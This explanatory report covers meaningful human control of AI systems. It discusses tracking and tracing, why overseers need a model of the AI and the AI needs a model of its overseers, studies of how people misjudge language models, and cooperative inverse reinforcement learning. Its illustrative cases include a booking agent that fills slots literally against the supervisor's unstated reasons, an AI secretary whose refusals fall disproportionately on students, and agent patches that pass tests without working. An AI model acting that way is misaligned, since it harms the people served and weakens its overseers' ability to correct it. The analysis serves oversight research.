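# Two directions of representation in meaningful human control: human models of AI and AI models of humans

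## What are the two directions of representation, and why does human control call for both?

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should remain in control of what an autonomous system does, and so remain morally responsible for it. The phrase began in debates about weapons and now also appears in work on self-driving cars, surgical robots, hiring software and AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. One influential attempt to turn the principle into engineering requirements includes a condition about representations, which are states of a person or machine that stand for something and guide prediction and action. In people, they are usually called mental models. The condition applies in two directions, so the people in charge need an adequate model of the AI system, and the system needs an adequate model of them.

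### From weapons to a theory of control

An early use of the phrase "meaningful human control" is in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence stated that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so promising only "human control" rules out very little. The group asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, which it said requires three things: information for the operator about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.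 These requirements cover what people must know, do and answer for, but not what the weapon should represent about its operators.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase from there to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where it was a central theme by 2014. They report that it still has no universally accepted definition and no place in international humanitarian law. Part of the problem is that people dropped the qualifier. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that more people were using the phrase without stating whether humans were supposed to control weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks.

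One worry behind the phrase "meaningful human control" was the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for a harm because the machine selected the action and no person had enough control over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops a theory of control meant to close this gap. It builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot make himself leave the house to help a stranger acts from a mechanism that fails to respond to a reason he accepts. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the mechanism is someone else's. The paper treats an autonomous system as one more part of the mechanism through which people act, and derives two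 necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking condition* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons had been different, the system would have acted differently. Good results alone do not show that a system meets this condition. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system under control must track both people's reasons and the facts that bear on them. The reasons must be human, but the condition does not specify whose they are. They may belong to the operator, or to someone earlier in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator.

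The *tracing condition* concerns people's understanding. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one person who

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

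The same person has to satisfy both clauses. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is still a responsibility gap, even though all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere in the chain. Tracking and tracing together also don't guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, which is why the commander is culpable.

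### The property about representations

An instruction to "satisfy tracking" gives a design team little to work with. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), a team from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design at Delft University of Technology, looked for more practical guidance. *Meaningful human control* proposes four properties for any system in which people and AI agents work together.

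Property 1 is that the system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which describes the situations in which it can and morally ought to operate, and that the AI agent stays within this domain. Property 3 is that the relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility and are not just scapegoats. Property 4 is an explicit link between the actions of the AI agents and those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

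Under Property 2, people and AI agents should have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system and its context. These representations should cover the tasks, the division of roles, desired outcomes, the environment, and each side's capabilities and limitations. AI agents should allow for people's physical and cognitive limits, and people should allow for the AI's limits so that they do not rely on it too heavily. Both should also represent the human reasons identified in the moral design domain and update these representations as those reasons change.

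Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that designers should enable AI agents to build and maintain representations of the humans and their reasons, and enable humans to form mental models of the AI agents and of the system as a whole. Designers have to decide how much detail is enough in each case. A car approaching a pedestrian may need to represent only the person's position and path, or it may also need to represent their age, goals and intentions. In the example of failure, the driver believes the car is driving while the car's software represents the driver as driving, and this mismatch about who has control results in a critical and unsafe state.

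The property requires representations to be both appropriate and compatible, two terms that are easy to confuse. A representation is *appropriate* if it is accurate and detailed enough for the task and the responsibility at stake. Two representations are *compatible* if they lead their holders to actions and expectations that fit together, even if their contents differ.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that each of the four properties is necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. They add that each property comes in degrees and has several dimensions, that more of it brings better tracking or tracing, and that a system with all four may still fall short. They set no threshold and expect the right amount to vary with the context. They took tracking and tracing as given, brainstormed what might bring them about, and grouped the ideas, but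 did not test experimentally whether the properties are necessary.

The claim of necessity applies to the property as a whole, so even if true, it does not establish that control needs each direction separately. A system that represents nothing about its overseers, but that they understand very well, still has roughly half of the property. Whether control needs both directions depends on what each one does.

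### The two models, and a hospital example

The *human model of the AI* is what an overseer, a person whose job is to direct, monitor or correct the system, believes about its capabilities, limits, goals and current state. When this model is wrong, people trust the system with work it cannot do or withhold work it could do, and they fail to step in when it would help.

The *AI model of the human* is the system's representation of what its overseers intend, what they know and what they have the authority to order or permit. It may be stored in the system's instructions, its learned parameters or a record of past exchanges. When this model is wrong, the system typically works competently, but toward a goal nobody intended or on instructions from someone who had no right to give them.

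This report uses an invented example of a hospital outpatient department where an AI agent rebooks appointments. When a doctor falls ill or a patient cancels, the agent searches the booking system, texts patients new times and confirms the ones they accept. It may move appointments within the department on its own but must ask before cancelling one. A supervisor gives the agent instructions, sees a log of its changes and is accountable to the hospital for the results.

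Suppose the supervisor believes that the agent reads the doctors' referral letters, when it actually reads only a priority code in the booking system, which clerks sometimes leave blank. When one doctor's clinic is cancelled, the agent treats patients with blank codes as routine, and a patient whose letter mentions a suspected tumour has to wait six more weeks. The supervisor sees the change in the log and lets it stand because she assumes that the agent took the letter into account. The agent had her priorities right, since it applied the rule "urgent patients first", but her model of the agent was wrong.

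Suppose instead that she knows exactly what the agent can read, and tells it to leave no gaps in the coming clinics. She also thinks no group of patients should wait longer merely because of how the department contacts them, but this limit is so obvious to her that she never writes it down. The agent offers each free slot to a dozen patients and books whoever answers first. Each booking is defensible, since the slot was free and the patient agreed. After two months, patients who are slow to answer texts, many of them elderly or in need of an interpreter, are waiting far longer than everyone else. The agent's model of her intentions included the instruction to fill the gaps but none of her reasons for it.

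Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related failure in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. In their example, an AI secretary handles a research-group leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a decent justification, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The secretary responds to *proximal reasons*, which bear on a single action ("this slot is taken"), but misses a *distal reason*, the leader's commitment to mentoring, which bears on the whole series of actions.

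Baum and colleagues also explain why the problem is milder when one person delegates to another. A subordinate learns the manager's wider purposes through training and shared work, and the manager can check by asking whether the subordinate sees why something matters. An AI agent hasn't learned a profession this way, and talking with it isn't guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. Baum and colleagues focus on conveying reasons to the agent, but managers also use these conversations to find out what a subordinate can and cannot do, so losing them damages the human's model of the agent too. Designers then have to deliberately provide the understanding that colleagues gain from each other by working together.

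The two failures at the hospital are distinct, but fixing either one could have limited the damage from the other. If the supervisor had known how literally the agent would read her instruction, she could have spelled out the rest of what she wanted or checked waiting times by age group. An agent that represented what she knew and did not know could have told her that it had no access to the letters.

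### Which condition each model serves

As a first approximation, the human's model of the AI serves tracing, and the AI's model of humans serves tracking. Clause (a) of tracing comes close to describing a good human model of the AI. The supervisor who believed in the letters did not satisfy this clause unless the correct information was within her reach, since she would then have been in a position to understand the AI. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with people's reasons, and representing those reasons is an obvious way to achieve this.

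One reason human control calls for both models is that neither is enough alone. An overseer with a good model of the AI understands it and can answer for it, but the AI may still miss what she cares about if its model of her is poor. If only the AI's model is good, it serves her purposes until something goes wrong, and then nobody is in a position to notice.

The approximation is rough, however. Clause (b) of tracing concerns people's understanding of their own position, which knowledge about software doesn't supply. People's models of the AI also matter to tracking, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators and their interfaces as part of the system that has to respond to reasons. In the case of the referral letters, the supervisor had a strong reason to protect the urgent patient, but her false belief kept that reason from affecting the booking. Cavalcante Siebert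 and colleagues likewise present representations on both sides as an aid to tracking. A system without a model of any person may still sometimes track reasons that its designers have built into it.

### When the parties disagree about what to represent

The supervisor in the hospital example knows, more or less, what she wants, so the agent has something to get right. The hiring scenario in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues lacks this advantage. Applicants record video answers to an employer's questions, and an AI agent scores the applicants by correlating their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The agent was trained on interviews with current employees and on those employees' annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists the candidates who pass. Applicants never see their scores,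 and neither they nor the employer get an explanation of them. The employer hopes to increase diversity and considers the software less prone to discriminatory bias.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observe that the meanings of soft skills such as teamwork are fluid, dependent on context and open to dispute. An applicant may take "competence" to mean the ability to do the job, while an employer may take it to mean whatever its managers have tended to reward. The software has a statistical pattern that connects faces and voices with past evaluations. If those evaluations were biased, a more faithful model of the employer's past judgements would carry the bias forward, against the employer's own stated aim, and the employer would have trouble discovering this without explanations. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want job seekers, employers and the AI agent to work from an aligned,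 job-specific meaning, and suggest that explaining scores in those terms could expose a mismatch. This is a larger task than making either model more accurate, because the people have to reach some agreement first.

The scenario is invented, but similar disputes occur. A complaint from the ACLU (2025), the American civil-liberties organisation, concerns a deaf employee of the software company Intuit who sought a promotion and had to take an automated video interview made by the firm HireVue. She had asked for human-produced captions and, according to the complaint, did not get them. After she was rejected, she received feedback advising her to "practice active listening". *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) also reports her allegation that the tool could not transcribe her speech accurately. ASE, an employers' association, reports that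 Intuit denies the allegations entirely and says it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. If the complaint is right, the interview partly measured how well she could hear and speak to a machine, and the company took the result as evidence of how well she would do the job.

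## What must overseers understand about an AI system?

The tracing condition requires a person who understands what a system can do, what its use may lead to, and that others may hold them responsible for it. Someone supervising an agent day by day needs a more detailed understanding. The hospital supervisor could know everything her booking agent can do without knowing what it is doing this morning. Her model of it has at least six parts, and she can be wrong about one and right about the rest.

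| Part of the human model | What the supervisor would have to know |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | The agent can search the booking system, text patients and confirm new times |
| Limits | It reads priority codes, some of them blank, and never sees the referral letters |
| Goals | It treats a filled slot as a success, whoever fills it |
| Present state | It has moved forty patients since eight o'clock and is waiting for twelve replies |
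| Likely effects | Patients who answer texts slowly will wait longer |
| Her own responsibility | The hospital and its patients will expect her to answer for the waiting times |

The vendor can document the system's capabilities and limits, and that documentation stays accurate until the software changes. The system's present state changes by the minute, so the overseer depends on a log or display to follow it. The system's likely effects depend as much on the patients as on the software, and the overseer may well know more about the patients than the vendor does.

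Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a more demanding list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider how its range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons that people operate; whether it can comply with the laws of war where it will be used; whether the mission may call for closer supervision; whether her staff could switch it off at once; whether the enemy could tamper with its software; and how much training its operators have. Much of this could not be in the weapon's manual because it concerns the staff, the enemy and the battlefield.

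A mistake in this picture can cause an accident even if nothing breaks. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a safety engineering method that describes a system as a controller acting on a controlled process. They look for causes of lost control in, among other places, the controller's "process model", which is its picture of the thing it controls. They chose the method partly because hazards can arise when every component behaves as intended. In the referral letters case, for example, the agent followed its rule correctly and the supervisor misread the result.

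### Predicting behaviour and knowing the mechanism

A person can predict a system well and still be wrong about how it works. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among users of AI companions, chatbots designed for a continuing emotional relationship. Users correctly notice that the companion adapts to them. They may then infer that the relationship has changed the companion itself, but the underlying neural network stays the same. The adaptation comes from earlier messages and stored notes, which people can edit and which the software feeds into the network with each new message.

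An overseer could make the same mistake. Suppose the supervisor tells the agent on Monday not to offer early appointments to patients who need an interpreter, and it complies all day. If she concludes that it has learned the rule, she will predict its behavior correctly only until the conversation ends and the software discards the text. If she knows that her correction exists only in that conversation, she will add it to the agent's standing instructions.

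Being able to predict a system's behaviour is enough to decide which routine work to hand over and to notice when a result looks wrong. Understanding the mechanism becomes important when conditions change, or when somebody has to find the cause of a failure and choose a repair. For example, someone who had only watched the results of the wolf classifier that relied on snow would have predicted them correctly until the classifier was given a picture of a husky in snow. The tracking condition raises the same difficulty, because a good record under similar conditions is weak evidence of what a system would do if the reasons or facts were different. To find out, people have to vary the conditions or learn which features the system uses.

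An overseer usually needs to know fairly simple facts about how an agent works: what it reads, what it stores and what it can change. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The programmer may then send sensitive data to an outside company without realising it. Correcting this belief takes one sentence and no knowledge of neural networks. Engineers who certify or repair the agent need to know much more.

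### When the knowledge is split

Somebody in the chain usually has the necessary technical knowledge, but that person may see no reason to act on it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapon example, the programmers satisfy only clause (a) of tracing, and the commanders, who overestimate the weapon, satisfy only clause (b). Combining the two groups doesn't help, because the programmer who knows that the weapon confuses two kinds of vehicle sees no reason to intervene in a mission, and the commander who would intervene doesn't know about the confusion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that some individual is both able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just to identify someone to blame afterwards.

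They attribute the commanders' overestimate to insufficient training or experience with the system. They also cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions tend to feel less responsible for the consequences. Official rules may therefore name a commander as responsible even though no one satisfies clause (b).

One remedy is a duty to check the system in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with collision-avoidance systems, which pilots normally obey in an emergency but sometimes ought to override. A pilot should check before the flight whether the controls allow the actions he may have to take. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a crash, his responsibility traces back to the neglected check. But he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their part, the responsibility may trace to them instead.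 Designers therefore also have a duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult.

This helps clarify what "in a position to understand" means in the tracing condition. If the hospital's vendor mentions the missing referral letters once, deep in a configuration manual, the supervisor could in theory have found out, but it would be a stretch to say that the vendor had put her in a position to understand. She needs to know, in terms she can act on, what the vendor's engineering knowledge implies for her patients, but she doesn't need that knowledge herself.

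### How well do people predict a language model?

A supervisor who has watched an agent handle fifty cancellations has to guess how it will handle a different kind of problem. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such guesses about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. A standard benchmark scores a model *f* on a fixed set of questions with the formula Σ *p*(*x*)·*t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *p*(*x*) is question *x*'s share of the set and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, people choose which questions to give a model based on what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), question *x*'s share of the questions people choose to give model *f*.

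A more capable model can make more mistakes in use if people overestimate what it can do. Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users recognize that the first is good only for arithmetic but conclude that the second can do any mathematics, they will ask the second single-variable calculus questions, and it will make more mistakes than the first.

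The researchers measured people's guesses with an online survey. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgements across 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The researchers then trained a small language model on these judgements to predict people's revised estimates, and compared its predictions with the answers of eight language models.

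For each question, they scored the match as *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the answer was correct, *b* is the believed chance that it would be, and α sets how heavily misplaced trust counts. They then scaled the average to between 0 and 1. Each α represents a user who hands over a question only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, for a user who needs 50% confidence (α = 1), but the worst, 0.379, for a user who needs 99% (α = 99). The much weaker Alpaca had the best score at 99%, 0.392.

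Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal in ranking rests on a gap of 0.013 in scores computed from estimated beliefs, so it is weak evidence by itself. The scores themselves are more worrying. At α = 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and a score around 0.38 means people gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. This was roughly true of all eight models.

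The respondents were lay people who had seen one answer from a model they knew nothing else about. A trained overseer with months of logs has far more evidence, and the models tested are now several generations old. Such an overseer's errors may therefore differ in size, but the overseer must still generalise from a limited record.

Overseers also judge individual outputs. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a language model's answer was to be correct, given the question and the model's explanation. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, a probability computed from its internal outputs, which users normally don't see. One measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly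 chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's internal signal separated the two fairly well. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose them. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models, and the two models answered only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice set correctly.

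Most participants also lacked knowledge of the subjects, whereas a booking supervisor knows her clinics. There was no evidence that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were better at judging GPT-3.5 than those who rated it lower (AUC 0.600 against 0.579). But the comparison relied on self-ratings, so it cannot show how professionals whose knowledge has been tested would perform.

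### People who supervise agents

Overseers of AI agents have to predict actions as well as judge answers. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people who had never used an AI agent, found that the agents' behaviour often clashed with what users expected, and that users misunderstood when and why they needed to take over. The interfaces gave few clear signs of what the agent could do or where it would stop, so users built their mental models by reacting to outcomes, which is a poor way to learn about actions that can't be undone.

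Experienced users have better models of AI systems but still take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily. The developers configured agents before giving them work, planned with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. They had trouble reviewing the agents' code, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The paper cites earlier research on patches that pass their tests but don't work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who took another shortcut by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

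Each shortcut relies on a belief about the agent, such as "it will follow its plan". These beliefs may be accurate enough for much of the work, and interviews cannot establish how often they lead to harm. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, so its practices may have shaped the results. Still, the developers know software unusually well, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to struggle more.

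Some developers have specific ideas about their agents' limits. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that agents carried out tasks very well but were likely to lose track of the product's direction unless people gave them a structure to work in. Developers therefore put much of their effort into the plan, stated what a feature should not do, and kept the plan visible while the agent worked. They also had several agents contribute to a plan and used the disagreements to find weak assumptions.

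Supervising an AI system may also weaken the knowledge that supervision requires. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey did not measure any loss of understanding, but the worry makes sense, because someone who no longer knows the code will find it harder to foresee the effects of the agent's next change.

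### What improves the human model?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend training and licensing users. Evidence from driving gives some support for training, since people who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than people who know only the controls. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *From Use to Oversight*, but their own experiment shows that teaching people how a system works can backfire.

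In that experiment, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants used one to write a cover letter. Half watched a video on how to use it, and the others watched a longer version that also explained how the software generates and filters its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. People who saw the longer video understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions.

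Rismani and colleagues suspect that the extra material led to overtrust. It explained where suggestions come from but did not teach viewers to spot bad ones, and hearing that the software filters its suggestions may have reassured them. The result comes from novices on a short task, so it does not show that professional training fails. A pilot with eight people found the opposite, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group and 22% of those accepted by the basic group. Tests of training should measure whether overseers catch more errors, because better answers on a questionnaire may not lead to this.

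A system's own explanations can also increase people's confidence without improving their judgement. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of a model's explanations and found that people trusted longer ones more. But long explanations made no meaningful difference to how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. This suggests that adding paragraphs of justification to an agent's log could make a supervisor more willing to approve bookings without helping her find the bad ones.

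Displays of uncertainty did better. Steyvers and colleagues tried wording such as "I am not sure" and "I am sure", and kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this simulation, people's estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers did not become more accurate, because people who realised that the model was probably wrong still didn't know what was right. A supervisor who can open the referral letter can check the model's answer against it, but the participants had no such source.

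The benefit of such displays also depends on how reliable the underlying signal is. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence separates correct from incorrect factual answers with an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.85 across methods and tasks. In one example, withholding enough uncertain answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of the correct ones. If the booking agent used a similarly reliable signal to flag bookings, the supervisor would either miss many bad ones or spend much of the day checking good ones.

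People may learn more from seeing an AI system fail than from seeing it succeed. Vafa and colleagues' model of human beliefs predicted that people would revise their view of a language model with probability 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. But the revised view may be no more accurate. For example, someone who sees one foolish mistake may dismiss a system that is reliable at the task in question.

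A hospital could combine these findings by showing supervisors past cases, including failures, and asking them to predict what the agent did before revealing it. Sanchez and colleagues list prediction tests among the established ways to find out what people believe about a system. This exercise would expose the mistaken belief about the referral letters within a few cases, but none of the studies described here measured whether such exercises improve oversight.

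### Are the systems too complex, or changing too fast?

Some people doubt that overseers' understanding can keep up with AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people are already becoming less able to oversee agents, and that human cognitive limits combined with very capable agents will lead to poor control. Nobody can follow every step of a large neural network, and by the time an overseer has learned how one version behaves, the vendor may have replaced it.

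The point about complexity is not decisive, because overseers don't need to know the whole mechanism. Clause (a) of tracing concerns capabilities and effects, which managers predict in their staff without examining anyone's brain. The comparison with staff is limited, though, because an AI system's abilities can be oddly uneven. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer ended up playing, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. A good record with one task therefore justifies less confidence about the next than it would with a person.

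Designers can also reduce how much overseers need to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car unable to deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on roads that keep cyclists away from it. Likewise, a booking agent that can only move appointments within one department has fewer effects for its supervisor to foresee than one with access to the whole hospital. This restriction makes the agent less useful, and people under pressure to save time will be tempted to widen its permissions before anyone understands the consequences.

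Rapid change calls for similar restraint. A human model of an AI system describes one version, so an update can make it false. The hospital can keep the old version until staff have rerun a set of test cases on the new one and told the supervisor what changed. This works for a booking agent with a limited job, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose agent, because users find new tasks for it faster than anyone can write tests.

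The objection is therefore right about some uses. If no one is in a position to foresee what an agent may do in a given use, clause (a) fails, and the agent is not under meaningful human control in that use. This is a reason to restrict the use, not to drop the condition. Whether people could ever understand systems far more capable than themselves well enough to control them is a harder question. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to such systems, and point out that there can be no evidence about this yet.

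## How can an AI system represent what its overseers intend and know?

An instruction is usually incomplete evidence of what someone wants. When the hospital supervisor told the booking agent to leave no gaps in the coming clinics, she wanted patients to get care sooner, but the agent had only her words. To serve her purposes, it needed to represent the intention behind them. It also needed to represent what she knew, because someone with a false belief can easily ask for something she doesn't want. Whether she had the authority to give the order is a separate question.

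### Proximal and distal reasons

The distinction between proximal and distal reasons helps to separate an instruction from the intention behind it. Baum and colleagues take it from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who applied it to vehicles that a person can drive or hand over to an automated system (dual-mode vehicles). A driver's reason to steer right at a junction is proximal, while her plan to get home safely and the traffic laws she must follow are distal. Distal reasons are usually more general and further in time from the action, and they explain the proximal ones. For example, the driver steers right because that is the way home.

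A car can respond well to a driver's immediate (proximal) reasons and badly to longer-term (distal) ones. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The car was steering itself because he had switched Autopilot on, and it would have slowed down if he had braked. He also intended to arrive alive, but the car failed to detect the lorry and had no way of detecting that he was not ready to take over, so it did not slow down and pull over in time. More human intervention does not always mean more control, because better automation could have responded better to this driver's reasons.

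One simple policy would be to follow a proximal reason only when it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. A car with this policy would swerve around a wreck that its driver hadn't seen in the fog, because she wants to get home safely more than she wants to drive straight ahead. It might also stop at the wreck and refuse to drive on, because the legal duty to help victims is more distal than the driver's plan to get home. People can reasonably disagree about whether they want such a car. The policy also depends on the system having the right distal reasons. A booking agent with a wrong idea of its supervisor's purposes would override her clear orders for something she doesn't care about.

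The supervisor could write down her distal reasons. Baum and colleagues propose a "normative agenda", a document that lists the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person. They don't expect the first version to be complete, so the supervisor revises it after inspecting what the agent has done. After seeing two months of waiting times, for example, she might add that slow repliers must not wait longer than other patients. By then those patients will already have waited longer, and an agent that could infer some of her reasons from what she does might have raised the problem earlier.

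### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that scores each outcome, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total score. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Its Bayesian form has four steps.

1. Describe the situation, including the actions open to the person and their likely results.
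2. List the reward functions the person might have, and give each a starting probability.
3. Choose a model of how a person with a given reward function would act. A common choice makes the probability of action *a* proportional to e^(α·EU(*a*)), where EU(*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after *a*. When α is 0 the person acts at random, and as α grows she picks the best action more and more reliably.
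4. Observe what the person does, and raise the probability of the reward functions that made this behaviour likely.

Suppose the booking agent moves a patient to an earlier slot with a different doctor, and the supervisor reverses the change. The agent considers two aims she might have, filling slots and keeping patients with their own doctor, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If she mainly wants to fill slots, she will rarely undo a change like this, say with probability 0.1. If she mainly wants patients to keep their doctors, she will undo it with probability 0.8. The probability of the second aim, given the reversal, is then

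(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

After a single click, the agent has gone from even odds to being nearly confident. The result depends heavily on the third step, the model of how she acts.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to give machines the right goals. The first is that a robot that adopts its owner's reward function will want coffee for itself when it should want to make coffee for her. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of getting the owner what she wants. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person performs the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were learning from her. But a person who wants a robot to make coffee will explain the steps, show it where the spare beans are, and let it try,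 even though these are not efficient ways to make coffee.

### Treating the inference as a shared task

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the situation as a game between a human **H** and a robot **R**. A *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game consists of

⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

Here S is the set of states of the world, and A^H and A^R are the sets of actions the human and the robot can take. T gives the probability of each next state after they act. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(*s*, *a*^H, *a*^R; θ) is the reward when the human takes action *a*^H and the robot takes action *a*^R in state *s*, if the goal is θ. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

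At the start, the human observes θ and the robot doesn't. Both then observe the state of the world, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Because the reward depends on the human's goal, the robot does better by learning the goal and the human does better by teaching it. Nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate objective. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) likewise explains the word "cooperative" by the human's incentive to act informatively so that the robot becomes more helpful.

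In this theory, the robot's "belief" is a probability distribution over the possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one best pair of strategies for the human and the robot depends only on the current state and this belief. The robot can therefore discard the interaction history as long as it keeps its belief up to date. This makes the calculation much easier, though still hard in realistic cases.

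They illustrate teaching with office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot starts with no information about θ. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is about 4 more than the 90 staples.

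In a simulation with 500 randomly chosen goals per condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot learn to navigate a grid from demonstrations by programs. It learned the goal better from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that earned the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment with people, who chose ingredients for a recipe that the robot had to work out. They succeeded more often with a robot that used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treated their choices as teaching, than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and most preferred working with the CIRL robot. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that the CIRL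 robot did better because it made use of teaching that people already do.

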